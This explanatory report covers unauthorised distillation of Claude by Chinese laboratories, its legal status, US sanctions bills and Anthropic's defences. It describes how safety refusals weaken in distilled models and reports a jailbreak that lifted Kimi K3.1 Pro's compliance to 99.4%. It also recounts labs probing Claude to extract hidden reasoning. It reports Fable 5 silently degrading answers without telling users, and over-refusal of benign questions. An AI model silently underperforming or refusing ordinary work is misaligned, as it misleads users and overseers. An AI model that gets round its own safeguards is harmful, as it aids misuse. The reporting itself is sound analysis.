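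### Why a copied model might not refuse

Anthropic has changed its wording on safeguards. In February it wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" them, which attributes the loss to copying. In October it wrote that companies had "in practice" released such models without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. The later wording describes the finished models but doesn't give a cause.

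Refusals will probably be lost in copying, because a student model learns only from the exchanges in its training data. Someone collecting programming help has no reason to ask Claude about nerve agents, so the data will contain no refusals on that subject. If Claude does refuse a request, the collector will probably discard the exchange as useless. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies for dangerous content, and closes abusive accounts. A laboratory can't copy these safeguards by saving Claude's answers.

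Training on copied text can also weaken refusals that the student model already had. Developers usually add refusals late in training, and further training on many examples in which the model always helps can partly undo them.

Some cautious behaviour could still carry over. Claude's answers to borderline questions may include warnings or decline part of the request, and a student would learn to imitate them if the collector kept those exchanges. Students can also pick up a teacher's hidden traits from unrelated data, as in the 2025 experiments that *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on. In one, a student trained on a teacher's lists of numbers acquired the teacher's preference for owls. But this effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. Claude and Qwen have different base models, so Claude's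 caution probably doesn't reach Qwen this way.

### Experiments on lost safeguards

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers of Meditron, a medical model. They then tested the distilled model, Meditron and the original Llama on 50 harmful medical prompts. The distilled model gave unsafe answers to 43, Meditron to 33 and the original Llama to 23, so distillation had made the Llama model less safe.

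However, the teacher answered 33 of 50 harmful prompts unsafely, so it had few safeguards to pass on and is a poor stand-in for Claude. The scoring is also odd, because at least 26 of the teacher's answers must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. By the researchers' separate measure of refusals, it failed to refuse only seven of the prompts (14%).

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that distillation on harmless tasks made student models from several families better at those tasks and more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and used automated judges to score the answers, so the size of the effect could differ in a full training run.

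*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found a more mixed pattern when it compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-following models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models agreed with stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary models. But they were much better at protecting private data, leaking it in 49.7% of cases in one extraction test, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary models. Distillation can therefore weaken one safeguard while strengthening another.

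Developers can also repair the damage. In *DART* (2026), a student model learned its teacher model's reasoning about when to treat groups differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. After the researchers audited and retrained the student, it was more accurate and less toxic than the model they started with. *SafeSteer* (2026) deliberately distilled safety from a teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student learned the safe behaviour without the excessive refusals.

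A Chinese laboratory that trained on Claude's outputs would therefore probably not get Claude's refusals along with its skills. But it could add refusals afterwards, as every developer has to, because a model that has only learned to predict text doesn't reliably refuse anything.

### Copying or the developer's choice?

Moonshot's recent models suggest that the developer's choices matter a great deal. In the July test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training while keeping general programming skills, and that it did not want to publish weights that would push the limits of AI's hacking ability.

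*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports tests for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers used a short, reusable text to get round its refusals, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

The 0.3% figure shows that a model from a company accused of large-scale copying can refuse requests. Those refusals may have come from Moonshot's own safety training, from copied examples, or from both. The 99.4% figure shows that the refusals are easy to defeat, but not that copying is the reason. Even when the model complies, its answer may not be useful, especially on hacking, since Moonshot says it removed training data on that subject.

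Publishing the weights is a separate cause of weak safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and fix weaknesses once someone finds them. UK AISI warns that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards and run a private copy. This applies equally to an American open model whose developer never copied anything.

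To isolate the effect of copying, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without Claude's outputs, then give both versions the same safety training. Moonshot or Alibaba could do this with their own models, and Anthropic could do it with an open one. Anthropic has said that its safeguards do not transfer in distillation, but it has not published numbers. Until someone runs this test on a large model, the evidence supports a narrower accusation than the one Anthropic made in February. Copying may give a developer dangerous abilities before it has built safeguards to match, but any weakness in the finished model also reflects what the developer did after copying.

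The cause of weak safeguards affects what safety contact could achieve. If a laboratory's model lost refusals through training on copied text, a Western developer could help by explaining how to restore them. Sharing the method would probably work better than sharing a ready-made set of refusals. *ThinkSafe* found that safety examples from another model family could make a student model safer but consistently damaged its reasoning, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the benefit depended on the choice of teacher model and not simply on its size or ability. If a laboratory knows how to build stronger safeguards but hasn't made them a priority, technical advice won't change much, but test results might, particularly if its customers or regulators see them too.

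With open weights, any such help has to come early enough for the developer to fix the model before publishing them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their findings on 23 July, which left four days to act on them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, but Struppek and colleagues' findings came out on 9 November. Unless they had warned Moonshot privately, a fix could protect later versions but not the copies people had already downloaded.

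## Is unauthorised distillation unlawful, and what has the US government done?

OpenAI and Anthropic object to distillation, however much it helped the Chinese models, because they had forbidden it and Chinese companies allegedly did it anyway under false names. But breaking a company's terms isn't always illegal. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on distillation, and no American developer appears to have sued a Chinese one over it by early December 2026. A developer that did sue would have to rely on laws written for other kinds of wrongdoing.

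### Breach of contract

The obvious route seems to be a claim for breach of contract. The developer would have to prove that the laboratory accepted the terms and broke them, and that the breach caused a loss.

It can be hard to prove that a laboratory accepted a developer's terms. If a reseller in Singapore opened the accounts and sold the replies to a laboratory in Beijing, the laboratory may never have agreed to them. The developer would have to show that the reseller was acting for the laboratory, or argue that the laboratory knowingly induced the reseller to break its contract. Acceptance would be easier to prove for the DeepSeek accounts that Anthropic says it traced to individual researchers.

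Loss is also hard to prove, partly because a laboratory that paid for its tokens brought the developer revenue. To win substantial damages, Anthropic might have to show that Kimi took customers from Claude and would not have done so without the copied replies. Nobody has published such a measurement for any of the accused companies' models.

American copyright law also overrides some contract claims. The lyrics website Genius hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its song texts and found the same pattern in lyrics that Google displayed. Genius's terms prohibited such copying, but Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of its contract claim, which the court considered equivalent to a copyright claim. A judge could reach the same conclusion about a contract claim over distillation. Anthropic would probably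 reply that it objects to deception and unfair competition, which go beyond copying. Some other American courts have also been more willing to enforce terms like Genius's.

### Copyright in the replies

To win a copyright claim, the developer would have to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the laboratory copied protected expression. American copyright law requires a human author, as an appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025, and a page of reasoning written by Claude probably has none. A customer might claim authorship through a detailed prompt, but here the customer is the distiller, so the copyright would not belong to the developer. The developers' terms also give customers the rights to the outputs.

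Even a valid copyright would protect only the wording. A distiller mostly wants the student model to learn the method, such as how to find a bug or check a proof, and copyright does not cover methods.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret owner suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that the owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant got it by improper means. Lying about one's identity can count as improper. But the Act permits reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions), and a company that sells replies to millions of people would struggle to show that each reply is a secret. Whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets is a novel question, according to Just Security.

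The developers' best precedent may be a 2020 federal appeals court ruling involving Compulife, which ran a database of life insurance prices. Anyone could look up a quote online, but a competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. The court held that taking so many could amount to misappropriating the database, even though each quote was public. A distiller could answer that enough quotes can reconstruct a price database, but no number of Claude's replies would let it reconstruct the model. The developer would have a stronger claim over complete reasoning traces if it normally shows customers only a summary.

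Prosecutors could use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime. Its more serious offence requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In their September advisory, the American agencies alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns.

### Computer fraud and false identities

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who deliberately access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. A company that sues under the Act must also show a loss, usually of at least $5,000. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money did not violate the Act, because the officer was allowed to use the database. Someone who honestly opens a Claude account and then trains a rival model on the replies is in a similar position.

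A laboratory that returns under a false name after a ban is in a weaker legal position. Facebook told the company Power Ventures to stop collecting data from its site and blocked its internet address, but Power Ventures carried on from other addresses. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 2016 that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Just Security suggests that computer fraud law may fit distillation better than trade secret law does, because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get round access restrictions. The defence would argue that developers let almost anyone sign up, so each new account was authorised.

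Prosecutors could also charge distillers with wire fraud. They would have to prove that someone used electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property through a lie that mattered. A lie about location matters if the developer would have refused access had it known the truth. Distillers could once have argued that they paid full price and meant no financial harm, but the Supreme Court largely ruled out that defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that access to a model, or the text it returns, is property. A developer can't sue under the wire fraud statute, but it could bring a fraud claim under state law.

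Using stolen payment cards or a real person's identity papers would be simpler to prosecute. But a reseller could have used them without the laboratory's knowledge, and convicting the reseller would not prove anything about the laboratory.

### Collecting from a company in China

The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, but they can refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest. They might well refuse to enforce a large award against DeepSeek or Alibaba.

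Arbitration offers better prospects because both countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. Anthropic's business contract sends disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco. However, an award generally binds only the parties to the contract, so Anthropic would again have to show that the laboratory was behind the accounts.

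An American court could also target a defendant's property outside China. That might work against Alibaba, which has large businesses abroad, but DeepSeek has few obvious foreign assets. Even a company with sales in the United States can resist paying for a long time. In 2020, a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million against Hytera, a Shenzhen company that had taken Motorola's radio technology, and the companies were still fighting over payment years later. Criminal charges would be similarly hard to enforce because the United States and China have no extradition treaty.

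A lawsuit would also have drawbacks for the developer, because the defendant could demand the records behind the attribution, including detection methods Anthropic prefers to keep private. Anthropic instead took its complaint about Alibaba to the Senate Banking Committee, in a letter dated 10 June 2026. According to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the alleged 28.8 million exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, which works out at 640,000 a day.

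### The White House memo

The White House had already addressed the issue in a memo that Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists the memo as NSTM-4. According to ASIS International, Kratsios wrote that distillers could "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. This wording suggests distillers remove safeguards on purpose, but the published experiments mostly show safeguards weakening as a side effect of training.

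The memo's practical promises are modest. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its commitment to share information with American AI companies about distillation attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". The government would also help companies coordinate and develop good defensive practices. Kratsios committed only to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

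The government's offer to share intelligence could still be valuable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already let developers exchange information about distillation, but they held back because they were unsure what American competition law allows rivals to tell each other. A government agency can warn each company separately without raising that problem. But a mistaken attribution would reach every developer with the government's authority behind it.

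The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. President Trump also signed a directive on military AI that included protecting American models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

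### Congress and the sanctions bills

In an April 2026 report covered by The Edge Singapore, the House Select Committee on China recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. It also asked lawmakers to have the Commerce Department consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to anyone on that list, and the government often refuses to grant one.

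The committee returned to the subject in November in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee, 2026), with recommendations headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Its other proposals include barring Chinese models from federal systems, with narrow exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Two bills propose sanctions for unauthorised distillation. The House bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) describes as bipartisan. Its counterpart is the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim introduced it with two colleagues, including Tim Scott, who chairs the committee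 that had received Anthropic's letter eight weeks earlier.

| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | BLADE Act (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 April 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Official assessment of who is responsible | Within 180 days of becoming law | Within 180 days of becoming law |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Entity List | Officials vote on each company | Commerce must add each company it identifies |
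| Freezing property and banning transactions | President may do so | President must do so |
| Latest known step | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April | Went to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |

The dates for the House bill come from Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. The bill's supporters could attach it to the annual defence bill. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

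The BLADE Act would require export controls and sanctions. The bill's text uses "shall" for both, although the announcement from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), describes the bill as authorising them. The president could waive either for a particular company, but only after certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest and explaining why. Just Security argues that sanctions work better as a threat the president can hold back while bargaining. The waiver preserves some of that leverage, but makes holding back sanctions politically harder.

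The BLADE Act defines an attack broadly. Using a model's outputs to improve another model counts if the user gets round access controls, uses false credentials, or merely breaks terms that prohibit such training. A start-up in Paris that opened a Claude account under its own name, paid its bills and trained a rival chatbot on the replies would meet the definition. The penalties apply to any foreign person who carries out an attack, not only those from the bill's "countries of concern", which don't include France. Breaching Anthropic's contract could therefore put the start-up on a list designed for threats to American security. A start-up in Ohio that did the same would not face the penalties, because the bill covers only foreigners.

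The bill would also punish foreign resellers who knowingly provide accounts to people barred by a developer's "location restrictions". That clearly covers a reseller supplying Claude to users in Beijing, but it may not cover one supplying a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore, which Anthropic bars because of its owners.

So far the US government has mostly warned and advised. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation as of October. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November on remote access to American technology. The rule could matter for distillation, since distilling a model through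 an API involves using it remotely.

### Did the accusers do the same thing?

American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. Just Security reports that when Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk has his own interest in the matter, since his company xAI has made similar complaints about Chinese distillers, but that doesn't make his charge against Anthropic wrong.

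The usual reply is that reading published text differs from opening thousands of accounts under false names. Three American rulings on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, help test both sides.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, but he did not excuse the company for downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. Anthropic settled the authors' claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

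The ruling treats how a company gets a text separately from what it does with it. On that reasoning, training a model on Claude's replies might be acceptable while collecting them through fake accounts is not, which is close to Anthropic's own position. The same reasoning counts against Anthropic, which got many of its books from pirate sites. The argument about published text holds for the books it bought and scanned, but not for the pirated ones.

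Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing text. American developers have an obvious interest in resisting that argument from authors, but they make a similar one about Chinese models that learned from Claude and now compete with it.

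The closest parallel is a ruling of 29 September 2026 against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). ROSS, like the Chinese laboratories, allegedly used a rival's product to build a substitute for it. But people write Westlaw's summaries, so Westlaw could claim copyright in them. Anthropic probably can't claim copyright in Claude's replies, so the ruling would help it less than the similarity suggests.

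American developers have also sometimes used text that its owners did not freely offer. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's software breached Reddit's terms by collecting users' posts for training even after the company said it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. Anthropic would need a very similar legal theory to sue a Chinese laboratory, though Reddit did not accuse Anthropic of using anything like 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

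The reply is right that the two sides differ in their use of deception, but it makes the accusers look better than their record justifies. The accusers' conduct also has little bearing on whether the distillers acted lawfully, since one company's piracy of a novelist's book does not entitle another company to deceive it. Just Security argues more convincingly that the remedies differ, because authors could sue Anthropic in an American court and won a large settlement, whereas Anthropic has little chance of collecting from a laboratory in Hangzhou.

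The Center for Data Innovation (2026) notes that the US government itself distils commercial models, under pressure to get round their refusals to answer military questions. The think tank considers this "categorically different" from unauthorised distillation because the government has bought or licensed the models, but it wants Congress to write the distinction into the House bill. The safety objection to distillation applies in both cases, because the process can remove a model's refusals whether or not the model is licensed.

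### When a contract dispute becomes a security matter

Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes distillation as a technical dispute that has become a policy matter. This lowers the standard of proof. In a civil case, Anthropic would have to show that its claims were more likely true than not, and the accused laboratory could question its witnesses. To add a company to the Entity List, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. They can rely on classified evidence, and American law largely protects their decisions from court review.

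Under the BLADE Act, officials could infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, or from how these matched its development schedule. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model would be evidence of this kind, although weak on its own. The bill directs officials to consult the developers who made the accusations, but does not require them to hear from accused companies before naming those companies.

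A government assessment could still improve on the information now public. Just Security notes that official findings on each laboratory might show how much distillation contributed to its models, though officials would have to examine the developers' raw records themselves.

Penalties also affect businesses beyond the two companies. Anysphere, the American maker of the programming tool Cursor, built one of its main models on a Moonshot model, according to Bot Mutiny. Blocking sanctions on Moonshot, unlike damages, would involve Anysphere, because its lawyers would have to work out whether it could keep using the model under Moonshot's licence.

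The original parties also lose control of the dispute. Moonshot could end a lawsuit by admitting the copying, deleting the data and paying Anthropic, but that wouldn't lift sanctions. The government could lift them in exchange for something unrelated, such as soybean purchases or rare earths. As part of a trade truce with China, Washington has already suspended a rule extending Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates of companies on the list. Chinese officials, who have threatened countermeasures, may reasonably conclude that the penalties depend as much on trade talks as on what a laboratory did.

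Unlike a lawsuit, sanctions could also restrict contact about AI safety. In its March proposal, Just Security recommended an exception for talks about AI safety and risk if the government put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. The U.S. Senate bill has exceptions for food, medicine, humanitarian aid and American intelligence work, but none for AI safety. Existing law protects some exchanges of information, so a phone call about a dangerous flaw might be allowed. But testing a model for a sanctioned laboratory, or helping the laboratory repair the model's safeguards, could count as a forbidden service unless the Treasury granted a licence.

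## Do the bans keep Chinese companies out, and whom else do they affect?

Neither sanctions bill has become law, so keeping Chinese companies out still depends mainly on what the developers can enforce themselves. In mid-2026 large Chinese companies were still finding ways to use Claude, and people in China could buy access to it for less than Anthropic charges. Anthropic has since reported more progress on the narrower aim of limiting what distillers can extract once they have access.

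### Companies that kept using Claude

The best evidence of continued access is a July 2026 Financial Times report that Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, had given employees corporate Claude accounts. Staff accessed the accounts through the company's intranet, which was connected to an Ant entity in Singapore, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did not provide accounts, but five employees said it had begun reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions.

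Ant's arrangement is much like the ones Anthropic wrote the ownership rule to stop. Ten months after the rule took effect, Anthropic was still trying to close such routes. ByteDance's scheme is harder to detect because a personal subscription has no shareholders to check. Anthropic's policy also bars employees of companies registered in China, but to enforce this, Anthropic would have to know where each subscriber works. Other companies got access through foreign subsidiaries that used Microsoft's cloud, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

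Using Claude at work in this way breaks Anthropic's policy, but it isn't distillation. Anthropic responded that it was the only frontier developer restricting sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad, and that it kept improving its detection and banning accounts. Neither statement rules out widespread evasion. Some companies clearly evade the rule, but the extent is unknown, since nobody has published a count of the Chinese-owned companies that stopped using Claude because of it.

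Companies accused of distillation also came back after bans. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba first used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and, when Anthropic banned them, quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Zhipu allegedly rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before it acts, so that it can remove them together.

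### The resale trade

Most people in China who want Claude don't work for a company with an office in Singapore, and many buy from proxy resellers, known in Chinese as "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market that serves professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies. Different suppliers obtain accounts, handle payments and sell to the public, and hardly any run the whole chain. When Anthropic bans one reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can be running within hours.

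Despite the ban, resellers in China commonly charge 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) for Claude tokens that Anthropic sells for $1. Some obtain their tokens cheaply by abusing discounts, splitting subscriptions or using stolen payment cards. Others cheat their customers by substituting a weaker model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by German researchers, in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 bought from Google.

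Resellers can also sell their customers' conversations, which pass through the resellers' computers and make good training data. Several Chinese developers have said that the real profit comes from these sales, although Qian could not verify how widespread they are. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' exchanges.

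If that is right, a laboratory can train on Claude's replies without opening an account. The prompts may have come from a student fixing homework code, so they would not look like distillation. Anthropic's published counts of exchanges might not include any of this copying.

Resale also hides dangerous users. Anthropic can see the reseller's account and connection but not the person behind the request. Someone seeking help with a weapon could use the same service as thousands of harmless programmers, and could spread the questions over several accounts so that no single account looked alarming. In one case Anthropic uncovered, an app studio in China used resellers to run fake dating profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

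Qian argues that this undermines safety methods that depend on identifying and suspending bad actors. Criminals would want anonymous access even if Anthropic served China, but the ban gives resellers many ordinary customers for criminals to hide among.

### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the check gradually and that it normally takes no more than five minutes. Users may face it when they open certain advanced features or during routine safety checks. Anthropic also requires it after seeing signs of resale or use from an unsupported region, and bans accounts that don't comply.

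TechNode concluded that the check shut out Chinese users without a passport. Anthropic's *Identity verification* lists national identity cards from "most countries" as acceptable, so TechNode's reading implies that Chinese ones do not qualify. But Qian could still use Claude from mainland China without being asked for identification.

A co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced the checks, according to The Information. The co-founder did not know whether the checks were the reason, and switched that weekend to another American programming tool, OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also excludes customers in China but did not require identification.

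Identity checks are a poor match for Anthropic's rules because a passport shows nationality, while the rules bar people by location and by who controls their employer. A Canadian who works for Ant in Singapore could pass the check. The location rule would allow a Chinese student in Toronto, but that student might worry about showing a passport.

The evidence that Chinese citizens abroad lose accounts because of their nationality is thin. EconoTimes reported that some users said they were banned after showing a Chinese passport, but others kept their accounts. Some of the bans may instead be due to where the accounts were opened, since Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for banning someone after a check. A student who opened an account in Shanghai and then moved to Toronto could therefore lose it despite now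 living in a supported country. Banned users can appeal, but Anthropic would need to publish results by nationality and place of registration to settle whether it treats Chinese passport holders differently.

The checks may also harm people who have never used Claude. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete identity checks in person, and warns that others could reuse their faces and documents for fraud. Qian's evidence on recruitment for AI accounts comes partly from informal conversations. A better-documented precedent is the black market around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to verify their identity. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30. If Anthropic makes its checks stricter, resellers have more reason to pay for real people's identities.

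### The hidden check in Claude Code

Users can see an identity check and decline it, but Anthropic also tried a method they could not see. It included code to identify Chinese users in an April 2026 release of Claude Code, according to ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that the feature could flag people who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. After users discovered the code, Anthropic described it as a March experiment against account abuse and distillation and said it would remove it. Alibaba told employees to delete Anthropic's software.

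The feature could help Anthropic detect users whose resellers disguise where their requests come from. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where other clues may be available. A secret check there is also more intrusive than one on Anthropic's servers. Programmers give Claude Code access to their files and let it run commands, so they have good reason to want to know everything it does. Anthropic has not published how many distillers the experiment caught or how many ordinary users it flagged.

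### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic took secrecy further when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its launch post described classifiers that detected requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer these requests instead, and the user would be told. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the system card, the technical document released with the model, described a further safeguard that the launch post left out. If a user asked for help developing frontier language models, Fable 5 would give less effective help without notifying the user.

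According to the system card, the hidden limits applied to people who wanted help building systems to develop a new model, such as those for training it across many chips. Suspected distillers got the visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. A university researcher could therefore trigger the hidden limits without intending to train on Claude's replies. Many accounts get the target of these limits wrong, including WinBuzzer (2026), which describes them as limits on suspected distillation.

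Anthropic could weaken Claude's answers by altering the user's prompt, adding signals to the model's internal calculations to push it towards a certain behaviour, or using a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

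That is a small share, but it affects the people most likely to notice and suffer from it. A researcher who asks Fable 5 why a training run keeps failing, and gets a plausible but poor answer, might spend days testing the wrong fix. Someone comparing Fable 5 with another model might publish a low score that reflected Anthropic's policy rather than the model's ability. If Fable 5 refused instead, both would at least know to look elsewhere.

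Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice to its user "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to protect its work and did not object in principle to visible filters. The policy analyst Dean Ball warned that silent changes could damage many kinds of research and might interest competition authorities. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect thought Anthropic seemed to be blocking others from advancing as it had. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic's own staff kept freedoms that the company denied to outsiders.

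Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it apologised and called invisibility "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust, and so takes longer to build, because users can probe it to find its limits. A hidden one could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. From then on, flagged requests about model development would also switch visibly to Opus 4.8.

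Anthropic's worry about probing was reasonable. Its September report describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Clear refusals presumably made it easier to tell which techniques worked. The researchers still had the better case, because legitimate users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Once a developer admits to secretly weakening some answers, its customers also have reason to wonder whether it weakened other bad ones.

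Visible filters create problems for researchers too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its ranking on independent tests dropped significantly when the testers counted refusals as failures. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" initially triggered the switch to Opus. These results reflect all of Fable 5's safeguards, and the protein question most likely set off the biology filter, so they are weak evidence of how much the safeguards against distillation hinder researchers.

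### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic's later defences concentrate on Claude's reasoning traces, which distillers value most. Customers normally see only a summary of the reasoning. But Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API also gives the customer's software a full copy, called a thinking block, encrypted so that the customer can't read it. The software sends the block back with the rest of the conversation in each new request so that Claude can use it.

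Distillers found that they could sometimes get Claude to reveal what was in a thinking block by changing the conversation before it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check introduced in response with Claude Fable 5.1. The API now rejects a request if the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block have changed since Claude produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a thinking block, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes saved conversations less useful after Anthropic bans the account they came from.

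The change also affects developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons. A company's programming assistant might exchange 200 messages with Claude on one task. To save money, its software replaces the first 150 with a short summary. Under the new rule, the next request produces an error because the history no longer matches. The company can switch to Anthropic's own tool for summarising conversations, or let the API discard the old reasoning. Without that reasoning, Claude may use significantly more tokens, which the company pays for.

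Anthropic expects the change to affect software that summarises old messages, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through a task. It hasn't said how many customers had to rewrite their software. To limit the disruption, it first applied the rule only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. It extended the rule to every API account with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything.

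Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, and that accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated probing more expensive, but it also means that the occasional customer is charged for a legitimate request blocked by mistake.

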